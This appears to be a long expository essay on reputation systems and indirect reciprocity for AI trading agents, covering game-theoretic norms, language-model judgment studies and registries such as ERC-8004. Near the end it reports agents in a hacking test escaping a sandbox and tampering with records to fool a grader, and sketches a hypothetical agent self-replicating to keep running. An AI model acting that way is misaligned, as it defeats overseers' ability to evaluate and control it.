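Image scoring considers only the act, so the gasket maker gets a bad reputation for refusing to help. Simple standing and stern judging both give it a good reputation, because the seller was a cheat. If the gasket maker had helped, its reputation would still have been good under simple standing but bad under stern judging. Under shunning, its reputation is bad whether it helps or refuses, because the seller who asked was bad.

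Under image scoring, a bad reputation also spreads. The next donor to refuse the gasket maker gets a bad reputation too, then the donor who refuses that one, and so on. An accident can start such a chain. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) reports that later theorists came to doubt image scoring because it can't keep cooperation stable when donors sometimes fail to help by mistake.

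The equations in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* can be used to estimate the damage. The estimate assumes that all agents help the good and refuse the bad, that they agree on everyone's reputation, and that 1% of intended help and 1% of judgements go wrong. The share of agents with a good reputation then settles at about 34% under image scoring or shunning, compared with about 98% under simple standing or stern judging. The gap arises because the norms differ in how they judge an agent that refuses to help a bad one, as the last column of the table shows.

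### Second-order free riders and the leading eight

Another weakness of image scoring is that it gives an agent no incentive to refuse to help a cheat, because any refusal harms the agent's own reputation (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023, *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*). The agent does better to help everyone. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such an agent a second-order free rider. Unlike a first-order free rider, it helps others, but it leaves other agents to bear the losses from punishing those who don't.

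Agents that help everyone do no damage while there are no cheats. But as these agents become more common, cheats find more donors willing to help them and start to do well. Simple standing doesn't prevent this, because it gives agents that help everyone the same good reputation as agents that refuse to help cheats. Stern judging prevents it by giving agents a bad reputation for helping a cheat.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that keep cooperation stable. In their framework, an observer may consider the donor's current reputation, the recipient's reputation and the donor's action. An assessment rule labels the donor good or bad in each of the eight resulting situations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A donor's choice may depend on its own reputation and the recipient's, which allows 2⁴ = 16 strategies. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading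 eight norms* reports that only eight of the 4,096 combinations sustained cooperation against both agents that never help and rare agents using any other strategy. These eight did so even with errors, and even when the recipient gained only slightly more than the donor lost.

These "leading eight" assign the same reputation in five of the eight situations. Helping someone good earns a good reputation and refusing someone good earns a bad one, whatever the donor's reputation was before. A bad agent can therefore recover its reputation by helping someone good once. A good donor who refuses someone bad stays good, which *The Reciprocity Gradient* calls "justified punishment". In the other three situations, the donor can be labelled either good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. Simple standing and stern judging are among the eight, while image scoring and shunning are not, because they label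 a donor bad for justified punishment.

Refusing to cooperate with a cheat is harder in a group, where it can also mean refusing a bystander. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 128 stable rules for a game in which three players can each contribute to a common pool. These rules kept cooperation high even when the gain from cooperating was small. Under all of them, players contribute if both of the others have good reputations, and a player with a good reputation withholds if exactly one of the others has a bad one. This protects the group from free riders, but the other good player loses out because it was grouped with a bad one.

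Twelve of the 128 rules can also leave a population stuck with bad reputations. Under these rules, recovering a good reputation depends on meeting good players, or is impossible in some groups. If too many players start with bad reputations and observers wrongly condemn much more often than they wrongly approve, nearly everyone ends up with a bad reputation and keeps it. Wei and colleagues suggest giving bad players a reasonable chance to recover even when good players are rare. This problem doesn't arise in the standard model for pairs, where the population always returns to the same level of good reputations.

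In the donation game, a donor who refuses to help a cheat keeps what it would have given up by helping. Other punishments, such as pursuing a complaint, require the punisher to give something up. To study these, Dasgupta and Musolesi trained groups of five agents by trial and error. After playing the prisoner's dilemma, agents could give up some of their own payoff to punish their partner or, in some versions, a player from someone else's match. Punishing a defector raised the punisher's reputation by two points, and punishing a cooperator lowered it by three. In some versions, agents could also use reputations to choose their partners.

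The better reputation alone did not lead agents to punish. When punishing a defector left the punisher 3 units of reward worse off overall, no group learned to punish or to cooperate. When a higher reward left the punisher 2 units ahead, every group learned to cooperate. Punishment by third parties then produced more cooperation than punishment by the wronged partner, and allowing both produced the most. Rewarding third parties for punishing can therefore solve the second-order problem, but in this experiment they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators, so groups that relied on the wronged partner earned the highest total reward.

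### When observers disagree

So far we have assumed that everyone agrees about who is bad. That might be nearly true in a marketplace with a single record, but agents that keep their own records will sometimes disagree, even if they all use the same assessment rule.

Suppose one observer has heard about the leaking seals and thinks the seller is bad, while another hasn't and thinks the seller is good. Both see the gasket maker refuse the seller. Under stern judging, the first approves and the second disapproves, so they disagree about the gasket maker as well. They would also have disagreed if the gasket maker had helped, with the verdicts reversed. Under simple standing, they disagree about the gasket maker after a refusal but not after help. Under image scoring, they agree in both cases because their opinions of the seller don't affect their judgment.

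In 2018 Christian Hilbe and colleagues showed that most of the leading eight stop being stable when observers form private opinions from unreliable information. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) explains that this happens because a first disagreement affects how observers interpret later actions, which leads to further disagreements.

If all agents apply stern judging privately, with the same 1% error rates as before, the equations imply that each agent eventually sees half of the others as good. An agent that never helps anyone also looks good to half of the others. Reputations then contain no information about conduct, so the most profitable policy is to help no one.

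Gossip is one way to bring opinions back into line. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, by Pires and colleagues, uses a model in which agents can gossip by adopting another agent's opinions. With enough gossip, private reputations become public, but agents then share their mistakes too.

Another remedy is to judge others on a finer scale than good or bad. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, note that private, noisy judgement can split a population into groups that hardly cooperate with one another, and show that finer-grained opinions can help. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (2025) also proposes reputations that change by degrees. When an observer misreads one act, its opinion then moves by a step instead of flipping,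 and later observations can correct it. Simple leniency has worked less well than generous tit-for-tat might suggest, as the 2021 work on generosity found that randomly approving of bad actors mostly added to the noise.

How the purchasing agent should judge a refusal therefore depends on where its information comes from. If the whole market uses one reliable record, the agent can safely treat a refusal to help a known cheat as good conduct. If the agent has only its own file, it can't assume that the gasket maker shared its opinion of the seller, and a cruder rule that ignores the seller's reputation may do less harm.

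### How language models judge

Agents built on language models already have assessment rules, although nobody chose them. To identify these rules, Pires and colleagues gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of one person (the donor) helping or refusing to help another (the recipient). Each description included the model's earlier opinion of the recipient, good or bad, and the model had to judge the donor in one word. The descriptions varied in wording, the kind of help and the two people's names.

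When the recipient was good, the models generally rated helping as good and refusing as bad. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which rated 85% of refusals as good. When the recipient was bad, the models' ratings differed widely. The table shows how often five of them rated the donor as good.

| Model | Donor helped someone bad | Donor refused someone bad | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 95.6% | 13.5% | Image scoring |
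| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 68.5% | Simple standing |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46.1% | 0.7% | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.5% | 82.6% | Stern judging |
| Grok 2 | 72.3% | 50.6% | None |

Within most model families, newer and larger versions had moved from image scoring towards simple standing. All 21 models are now old, so their individual scores matter less than the spread between them. Two models from the same developer could differ greatly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved of refusing to help a bad recipient 62% of the time, excluding the many cases where it declined to answer. In one of those cases it said it had too little information to call anyone good or bad, which was arguably the best answer.

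Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 agents who all adopted a language model's verdicts on who was good or bad. Each agent always helped, never helped or helped only those judged good, and tended to copy whichever strategy earned more. The recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up. When reputations were public, agents helped in about 96% of interactions under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Most of the models produced helping rates between those of image scoring and simple standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to the highest rate.

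When reputations were private, the ranking of the rules changed. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's rule fell to almost zero, the worst result of the models compared, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, still produced a moderate amount. The simulation assumes that everyone consults the same model and accepts its judgments, so the results can be used to compare rules but not to predict how people would behave. They show that no one rule is best for both shared and private reputations.

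Small inconsistencies in judgment also affected cooperation. GPT-4o judged actions toward bad recipients much as simple standing does, but its verdicts supported little cooperation because it also approved of about a fifth of refusals to help someone good.

The models' verdicts also depended on the gender and region that people's names suggested. On average, models were more likely to approve when a woman refused to help a man and less likely when a man refused to help a woman. Region mattered especially when the donor and recipient seemed to come from different regions. Changing the names' gender or region shifted the chance of a good verdict by up to almost 10 percentage points. The situation had a larger effect. Models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient if the recipient needed something specific, such as money for food, and the description spelled out the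 cost and benefit.

It is defensible for a judgment to depend on need, but not on names. Sensitivity to names is particularly serious in a reputation system because a biased verdict also affects how other agents treat the donor later.

Prompts can change the rule a model uses to judge others, but not always in the intended direction. Telling models that the goal was to maximise cooperation moved them towards image scoring, which works best when reputations are private but falls well short of the best rule when they are public. When asked to imagine everyone judging as it did, Llama 3.1 8B condemned almost everybody. It rated donors who helped a good recipient as good only 2% of the time, down from 85%.

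Wei and colleagues found a similar preference for image scoring in the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model fifty times to judge each possible action in their three-player game. Given only the rules, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation. Explaining that defection can sometimes be acceptable, or describing what the leading eight have in common, made them more willing to approve of punishment when both other players were bad. Even then, they usually condemned a good player for withholding from a group with one bad member, although the stable rules for groups require withholding in that case. Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are too forgiving to be reliable judges of reputation. That criticism assumes that the main aim is to stop free riders, and someone who cared more about the innocent third player might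 prefer the models' answer.

### Whether models act on reputations

Tewolde and colleagues tested how well reputation works compared with four other mechanisms. They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning (counted as two). All had instructions to maximise their own points.

They played four games. The prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game work as described earlier. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5, and the player who names the lower number gains at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the return.

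With no mechanism, the models played once. Under repetition, they had an 80% chance of facing the same partners again after each round. Under reputation, they met new partners each round and saw what those partners had done in the last three rounds. A fuller version also showed how the partners' own past partners had behaved. Under mediation, players could let a third party choose for them according to a plan announced in advance. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on what each player did.

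Rescaling the average payoffs, so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates, gives these results:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's actions only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
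| Reputation, fuller history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

All of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in theory, but reputation did much worse than the others on average. It recovered two thirds of the possible gain in the trust game and essentially none in the traveller's dilemma.

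Payoffs were lower with the fuller history in all four games, even though players need it to tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories badly, and note that people also tend to judge by actions alone. But the evidence that the extra information does harm is not strong. When they varied the length of the history and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, the fuller version did slightly better in two of the five settings.

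The strangest finding is that, in the reputation condition, models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had just defected. A good record was therefore better than a bad one but worse than none, so even an agent that had behaved well would have had a reason to discard its record if it could.

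This may only reflect the order of the rounds. Partners had no history only in the first round, before anyone had seen a defection. By the time a partner had a good record, the model had usually met other players and may have become pessimistic about all of them. Introducing newcomers in later rounds could separate the two explanations. Indirect reciprocity also requires a model both to respond to its partner's reputation and to behave better when others will see its own choice, and it would help to measure these separately, as Jung and colleagues propose.

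Zhu and colleagues got much better results by letting agents talk. Their agents played the donation game and never met the same partner twice. After each decision, the recipient sent a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. These are the shares of decisions in which agents helped when the game had no fixed end:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
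|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Each figure is an average over five runs, and the results for the last three models varied greatly between runs. The reasoning models also responded to incentives as the theory predicts. When the game had a known last round, they mostly refused to help, even when agents could gossip, whereas some chat models kept helping.

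Zhu and colleagues' agents received a verdict with each report, while those in *CoopEval* had to draw their own conclusions from a list of moves. This may explain some of the difference in results, but the studies also used different games and models, and *CoopEval* mixed strong and weak models in the same population.

Agents can lie when they gossip, so Zhu and colleagues added two colluders who never helped, praised each other and made false accusations against everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the colluders. They compared the messages with their own experience, discounted the false accusations and gradually stopped helping the pair. A purchasing agent that hears a single warning about a seller it has never met can't check the warning this way, because it has no experience to compare it with.

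The content of the messages also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a single digit, 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents were told which digit meant good. Even then, several models did worse than with full messages. An agent that sees only a "0" next to the gasket maker's name can't tell that the company the gasket maker refused was a cheat.

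## Reputation scores and the question of whose record it is

Buyers in a large market look at a score that a reputation system has computed from a seller's history, and rarely read the whole history. How a purchasing agent treats a seller it has never met can therefore depend on the formula for that score and on whose name the ratings are recorded under.

### From a record to a number

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score that uses past deals to estimate how likely the next one is to go well:

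score = (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2)

The score is the mean of a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate of good conduct is, given the record. The extra 1 in the numerator and 2 in the denominator amount to starting every seller with one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one, so a single deal can't push the score to 0 or 1.

| Seller | Good ratings | Bad ratings | Score |
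|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Newcomer | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Unreliable | 3 | 7 | 0.33 |

Any seller with more bad ratings than good can raise its score by coming back under a new name. The unreliable seller's score would rise from 0.33 to 0.50.

The formula doesn't specify what counts as one rating. Suppose the leaking seals were the seller's first sale. If the buyer rates the whole delivery as bad, the seller's score is 0.33. Jøsang and Ismail also allow a rating to be partly good. Since 160 of the 200 seals held, the buyer could rate the delivery 0.8 good and 0.2 bad, which gives a score of 0.60. Rating each seal separately gives 0.80, but wrongly treats 200 seals from one batch as independent pieces of evidence.

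Old ratings may no longer describe the seller, so Jøsang and Ismail multiply the weight of all earlier ratings by a forgetting factor whenever a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.9 per period, a rating 20 periods old keeps 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of its original weight.

Forgetting also limits how much a long good record protects a seller that starts to cheat. With one deal per period and a factor of 0.9, the weights of all past deals never add up to more than 10, so even after years of perfect deliveries a seller's score levels off at 11/12, or 0.92. One bad delivery then lowers it to 0.83. Without forgetting, the score of a seller with a thousand good deliveries would drop only from 0.999 to 0.998.

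### What a good record is worth

The value of a reputation is hard to measure from ordinary sales because sellers with good records may also have better goods. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports a field experiment that avoids this problem. An established dealer with a high reputation sold vintage postcards in matched pairs of lots, one under his usual name and the other under new names he had created. Buyers were willing to pay more for the lots sold under the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price. Because the same man sold equivalent goods under both kinds of name, the difference measures how much buyers paid for the record.

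A further experiment compared new names with and without bad ratings. In an earlier version of the paper, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2003) reported that one or two bad ratings had no effect on price, even though these sellers had few good ones. This is surprising because, under the Beta formula, one bad rating would lower the score of a seller with three good ratings from 0.80 to 0.67. Buyers may already have expected so little of new sellers that a complaint did not lower their expectations. Other studies from around 2000 found that bad ratings lowered prices, at least for some kinds of goods.

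*How Effective are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) compared three laboratory markets: strangers trading without feedback, strangers trading with feedback, and the same people trading repeatedly. Feedback made trade among strangers substantially more efficient. But a buyer who tries an unknown seller and reports the result bears the whole risk, while every later buyer benefits, so buyers take too few such chances. The market of repeat partners didn't have this problem. A companion paper, *Trust among Internet Traders*, found that sellers' own morals weren't enough to keep trade going without a feedback system.

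There is less evidence about AI agents outside simple games. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) placed them in a simulated world where they could talk, fight and use up a shared environment. When agents could remember each other's reputations, the share of the environment that survived rose from 40% to 54%, or from 46% to 61% in the version that allowed lying, but the number of attacks hardly changed.

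### How traders spoil the ratings

When both sides of a deal rate each other, a buyer who reports a bad delivery may get a bad rating in return. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions that eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, had to urge users to leave negative feedback where it was warranted, apparently because they feared retaliation. Direct reciprocity damages indirect reciprocity in this case, because the threat of retaliation between two traders keeps information from everyone else.

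Scores are inflated when unhappy buyers don't report bad deals. A seller with seven good deals and three bad ones should have a score of 0.67, but has 0.89 if the three unhappy buyers say nothing.

Friedman and Resnick also describe a buyer who, after a mix-up, received a cheque for more than the price of the item and a request not to leave a negative comment. The size of the payment suggests that the seller cared a good deal about the record, but the record then contained no trace of the mix-up.

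*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2010) shows, with data from eBay and the laboratory, that changing how feedback reaches traders can reduce this distortion and lead to more trust and more efficient trade. For instance, a market can hide both ratings until both sides have submitted them, so that neither can base its rating on the other's.

Traders can also manufacture praise. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and by making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. A trader can use a good reputation to commit one large fraud, and a score that gives every sale the same weight makes this easier, because fifty honest postcard sales cost little to arrange. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to ratings from valuable deals.

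### Why newcomers pay for cheats

A seller with a score of 0.33 has a reason to start again at 0.50 only if buyers treat newcomers better than they treat sellers with bad records. Buyers could remove the incentive by treating both equally badly, but this would harm sellers who really are new. Friedman and Resnick worked out how large this harm has to be.

In their model, players meet a random partner each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other gets −1. Everyone can see what each name has done. After each round, some players leave and new ones replace them.

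If players can't change names, defecting for one round against anyone who has just cheated is enough to deter cheating. If they can change names freely, a cheater can avoid this punishment by returning under a new one. Friedman and Resnick's alternative is for newcomers to cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them and go unpunished.

Suppose one player in ten leaves after each round, and let q be the probability that an established player exploits a newcomer. A player who cheats an established partner gains 1, then returns as a newcomer. Nine in ten of its potential partners are established and will exploit it with probability q, leaving it with −1 instead of 1, an average loss of 1.8q. It also loses its own chance to exploit newcomers, worth 0.1q. The player had a one-in-ten chance of leaving anyway, so the expected loss from cheating is 0.9 × 1.9q, or 1.71q.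 This must be at least 1 to deter cheating, so q must be at least 0.58.

Newcomers can therefore expect to be exploited in more than half of their meetings with established players. Their average payoff in the first round is about −0.05, slightly less than they would get if everyone always defected. They recover part of the loss later by exploiting others. The average payoff across all players is 0.95, compared with 1 for full cooperation.

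A society can't avoid this loss by choosing more carefully whom to distrust. Trusting newcomers unless somebody cheated in the last round, for example, wouldn't help much, because in a large population someone nearly always has, if only by mistake. Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and errors occur at a small but steady rate, no equilibrium does significantly better than dues. The dues fall on honest newcomers too, because nobody can tell them from cheats who have returned under new names.

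In practice, the dues newcomers face are usually milder than open exploitation. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send their cards first. The postcard dealer got lower prices when selling under new names. The language models in *CoopEval* imposed no dues, and even favoured partners with no history.

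Entry fees could take the place of dues, but a fee that deters a wealthy cheat may also keep out an honest trader with little money. Friedman and Resnick prefer what they call once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. A trusted intermediary checks who a person is and certifies one pseudonym for them in each market. Cryptography lets the intermediary sign the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone could sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. People can refuse a certified pseudonym, but others then have good reason to distrust them.

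Ford and Strauss (2008) likewise argue that accountability usually fails because online identities are disposable, and rarely because they are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each gets one online persona. Both schemes depend on each person having one body. Software has no single body, so an intermediary for AI agents would have to decide what should be limited to one name.

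### False identities in bulk, and a test of the defences

Someone who can create one new name can usually create a thousand and use them to rate one another. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. A hundred fake good ratings would raise the unreliable seller's score from 0.33 to 0.93. Fake bad ratings could ruin an honest rival's score as easily.

One defence is to give more weight to raters who have good reputations. Under Jøsang and Ismail's version of this rule, a rating from someone with no good ratings has no weight, so a thousand new accounts can't raise anyone's score. But this also excludes ratings from honest newcomers. The rule also does little against a patient ring like the painting sellers, who had earned some of their ratings honestly.

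*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) tests a working reputation system for AI agents against several forms of dishonesty. The system, Cairn, lets an agent look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and leave a rating afterwards. A small model can write the ratings automatically, which makes missing ratings less likely.

Cairn uses the Beta formula with two changes. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, and the score moves towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. Cairn computes a confidence of n/(n + 3), where n is the total remaining weight of the ratings, then averages the Beta score, weighted by the confidence, with 0.5, weighted by one minus the confidence. A single new rating of the worst kind gives a Beta score of 0.33 and a confidence of 0.25, for a combined score of 0.46. Cairn also reports the confidence,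 so a buyer can distinguish a newcomer from a seller with fifty good deals and fifty bad ones, although both score 0.5.

Because the half-life is short, a cheat can wait for its bad ratings to fade instead of changing its name. With ten fresh ratings, the unreliable seller in the table would have a Cairn score of 0.37. If it stayed away for two weeks, its score would rise to just under 0.50, while the established seller's would fall from 0.76 to 0.51. A three-day half-life may suit a web service that could break or recover overnight, but it is very short for a supplier that ships once a month.

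In Chard and colleagues' simulations, agents chose other agents to do a task, saw whether the result was right and rated them. Some agents gave wrong answers and some lied in their ratings. When raters were truthful, scores matched the real accuracy of unreliable agents to within 0.017 on average. Agents that performed well at first and then got worse were caught in 95% of cases during the simulated period.

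Dishonest raters did almost no damage while they were a minority. But as slanderers, who gave everyone else a zero, approached half of the population, the system condemned nearly all the honest agents. It could also detect groups that praised each other and condemned outsiders, but only while those groups were a minority. These results are reassuring where a majority of raters is hard to fake, but in a market where new identities are free, one person can create enough of them to form the majority. Chard and colleagues acknowledge that these Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat.

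They also varied how agents used the scores, measuring detection on a scale where 1 means that the system flagged every bad agent and no honest one. Detection was perfect when agents ignored the scores and picked partners at random, and 0.94 when they merely favoured high scorers. It fell to 0.07 when they refused every agent below a cut-off, because nobody dealt with the suspects and produced new evidence about them. Taken literally, the cut-off also excluded newcomers, since it required some confidence in the score as well as an adequate score. A purchasing agent that places a few small, protected orders with doubtful sellers therefore helps other buyers by producing new evidence about those sellers.

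Favouring high scorers produced a cycle in which a flagged agent got little work, its bad ratings faded, other agents tried it again, and the system flagged it again. This exposes the community to an occasional bad deal, but it also gives an agent that has improved a chance to show it.

Cairn's field test examined Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. A language model rated three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters, and 10% of the agents averaged below 0.35. The ratings had essentially no correlation with the platform's "karma" points or upvotes. A second model's ratings largely matched the first's, though both models may make the same mistakes, and writing a sensible comment is a different skill from delivering sound goods. The result still suggests that a buyer shouldn't treat popularity as a reputation for reliability.

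### Five places to keep an agent's record

All these formulas depend on knowing which ratings belong together. A human trader's ratings belong to that person. An AI agent's ratings could belong to at least five things: the account it trades under, the running instance (one copy of the program with its own memory), the version of the model, the developer that trained the model, or the operator that deployed the agent and gave it instructions. The choice affects how a buyer will treat the agent after one of these changes.

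| Record belongs to | The developer retrains the model after a fault | One of a thousand copies cheats | The agent gets a new owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The old ratings stay | Every copy using that account shares the bad rating | The new owner inherits the ratings |
| Instance | The replacement starts with no ratings | Only that copy has the bad rating | The ratings stay with the copy |
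| Model version | The new version starts with no ratings | Every agent on that version shares it, whoever runs it | The ratings stay the same |
| Developer | The old ratings stay | All the developer's models share it | The ratings stay the same |
| Operator | The old ratings stay | All of that operator's copies share it | The new owner's own ratings apply |

Suppose the seller's model tended to describe untested goods as tested, and the developer has since retrained it to stop. If the record belongs to the account or the operator, a seller with three good ratings and seven bad ones keeps its score of 0.33 and needs four good deals in a row to match a newcomer's score. That is too harsh if the retraining worked. But if the record belongs to the model version, even a trivial update would erase it, and useful evidence would be lost because a retrained model probably keeps most of its other habits.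 A buyer would do best to keep the old ratings on file and check the new version for the particular fault.

Whether a thousand copies of an agent should share one record or have separate ones depends on why one of them cheated. Suppose each copy has made one sale, and only one cheated. With separate records, the cheat has a score of 0.33 and the others have 0.67. With a shared record, each has 0.998. If all the copies run the same model with the same instructions and one happened to give a dishonest answer, the shared score is the better predictor for all of them, including the one that cheated. But if that copy had picked up a malicious instruction that was still in its memory, its own score would be the better predictor of its conduct.

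Both methods create incentive problems. With separate records, an operator can shut down the copy at 0.33 and start another at 0.50, so a thousand instances amount to a thousand easily replaced pseudonyms. With a shared record, one fraud lowers the score only from 0.999 to 0.998, so an operator could let one copy in a thousand cheat on a very large order with little damage to its reputation. Weighting ratings by the value of the deal would make such a fraud lower the score more. Attaching the record to the model version creates even worse incentives, since it penalises other firms that use the same model and had no part in the fraud.

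If the buyer of a well-rated account gives the agent new instructions, the old ratings are weak evidence about what it will do. But allowing such sales also has a benefit. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis showing that traders who can sell their names when they leave have a reason to behave well until the end. Most of the harm comes from keeping the sale secret. If the record shows the date of the sale, later buyers can discount the earlier ratings, and the old owner still gets something for a good name, though less.

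No single carrier works well in all three cases, because prediction and incentives require different ones. To predict an agent's conduct, a buyer needs the record of whatever produces that conduct, which is the model version together with its instructions, memory and tools. Ratings can influence conduct only if the consequences reach someone who can change it and will feel the loss, usually the operator and sometimes the developer. A system could serve both purposes by labelling every rating with the account, model version, operator and date, so that readers can group the ratings as needed. The operator label matches what Arbel, Goldstein and Salib call thin identity, but there is no obvious label yet for what they call thick identity, that of the AI itself.

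The law seems to favour treating the record as the operator's. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko says that a company is fully liable for its security-testing tool even when the tool runs on another company's model, and that suing the model's vendor afterwards rarely works.

Labels help only if someone can fill them in. In 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026), Hugging Face could not identify the model behind the attack, and learned whose agents they were only when OpenAI disclosed five days later that they came from its own internal test of hacking ability. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, reports that there were about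 700 agents and that they tried to tamper with their own records to fool an automated grader. A single entry under OpenAI's name, in a record its agents couldn't edit, would be of some use to a future victim, while 700 separate records for agents that nobody will meet again would be worthless.

### A public registry for agents

The ERC-8004 standard for the Ethereum blockchain mostly ties the record to the account. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft in August 2025. The standard sets up three public registries, for identities, feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. According to RNWY's *ERC-8004*, it launched on the main Ethereum network on January 29, 2026, and more than 24,000 agents registered in the first week. RNWY has an interest in pointing out the standard's weaknesses because it offers an add-on meant to fix them, but the specification confirms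 several of them.

Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification, each agent is a token that its owner can sell. The ratings belong to the token, so a new owner inherits them. The owner can also change the file that describes the agent and points to its software. An owner could therefore build good ratings with one program and then replace it with another. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one developer complained that an agent's registered identity doesn't include its language model, even though the model strongly affects its behaviour. Raters can optionally attach a file with further details.

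The standard has also changed who may leave a rating. In the early drafts, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could rate it. This blocked some spam, but an agent that planned to cheat had good reason to withhold permission. In the version that RNWY describes, anyone except the agent's owner can leave feedback, so agents can no longer block raters, but false ratings are easier to leave. According to the specification, fake identities can inflate reputations under either rule, and other companies are relied on to work out which raters deserve trust. RNWY reports more than 13,000 registrations in one week, some in clusters whose wallets were created at the same moment.

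The standard sets no expiry date for ratings. A rater can revoke one, and anyone can attach a reply, such as proof of a refund, but the blockchain keeps the original entry permanently. Whoever calculates a score from the entries decides whether to ignore old ones. An owner can still easily escape a bad record by registering the agent again as a new token. An agent registered on two blockchains also has two unconnected records.

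RNWY's remedy is a second token that can't leave the wallet that first received it. If someone sells the agent, the second token stays behind and buyers can see that the owner has changed, though the owner could still sell the wallet's private key along with the agent. RNWY likens this to Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, which it only partly resembles. Their scheme depends on an intermediary who makes sure that nobody gets a second identifier, while RNWY's token doesn't stop an owner from opening another wallet.

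### Credit records for agents with no owner

Several other projects aim to connect agents to the people responsible for them. Lopez describes the Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation launched as a project on November 10, 2026. It would let people trace an agent to whoever launched it, much as domain names and security certificates help people check who runs a website. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that the US senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents.

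Lopez is concerned about agents that have no operator. He imagines one called Lucy that has copied itself to a rented server and pays its expenses from a wallet that only it controls. Nobody has documented such a system, though Lopez argues that current technology would allow one. Since there would be no operator whose record could be kept, Lopez calls for an AI credit system.

The AI Rights Institute, which Lopez founded, argues in *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe* that people with bad records struggle to get loans, insurance and work, which gives even selfish people a reason to behave. An autonomous AI needs computing power as people need food. If suppliers could be liable for harm their customers do, they would want to see a customer's record first, and an agent that wanted to keep running would protect its own record. The institute is building RNWY as a first version of such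 a record.

The argument requires an agent that plans ahead, cares whether it continues to run, and cares about this particular copy and wallet. If Lucy can copy itself to a new server under a new name, a bad credit record costs it only the extra amount suppliers charge agents with no record. To deter this, suppliers would have to charge every unknown agent heavily, including honest ones on their first day. Two readers replied to the institute that reputation systems can become coercive if the wrong people control them, or can "harden into score-based exclusion". Exclusion would be unusually severe for an ownerless agent, because it couldn't run without computing power and so couldn't earn a better score.

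## Past conduct as evidence of future conduct

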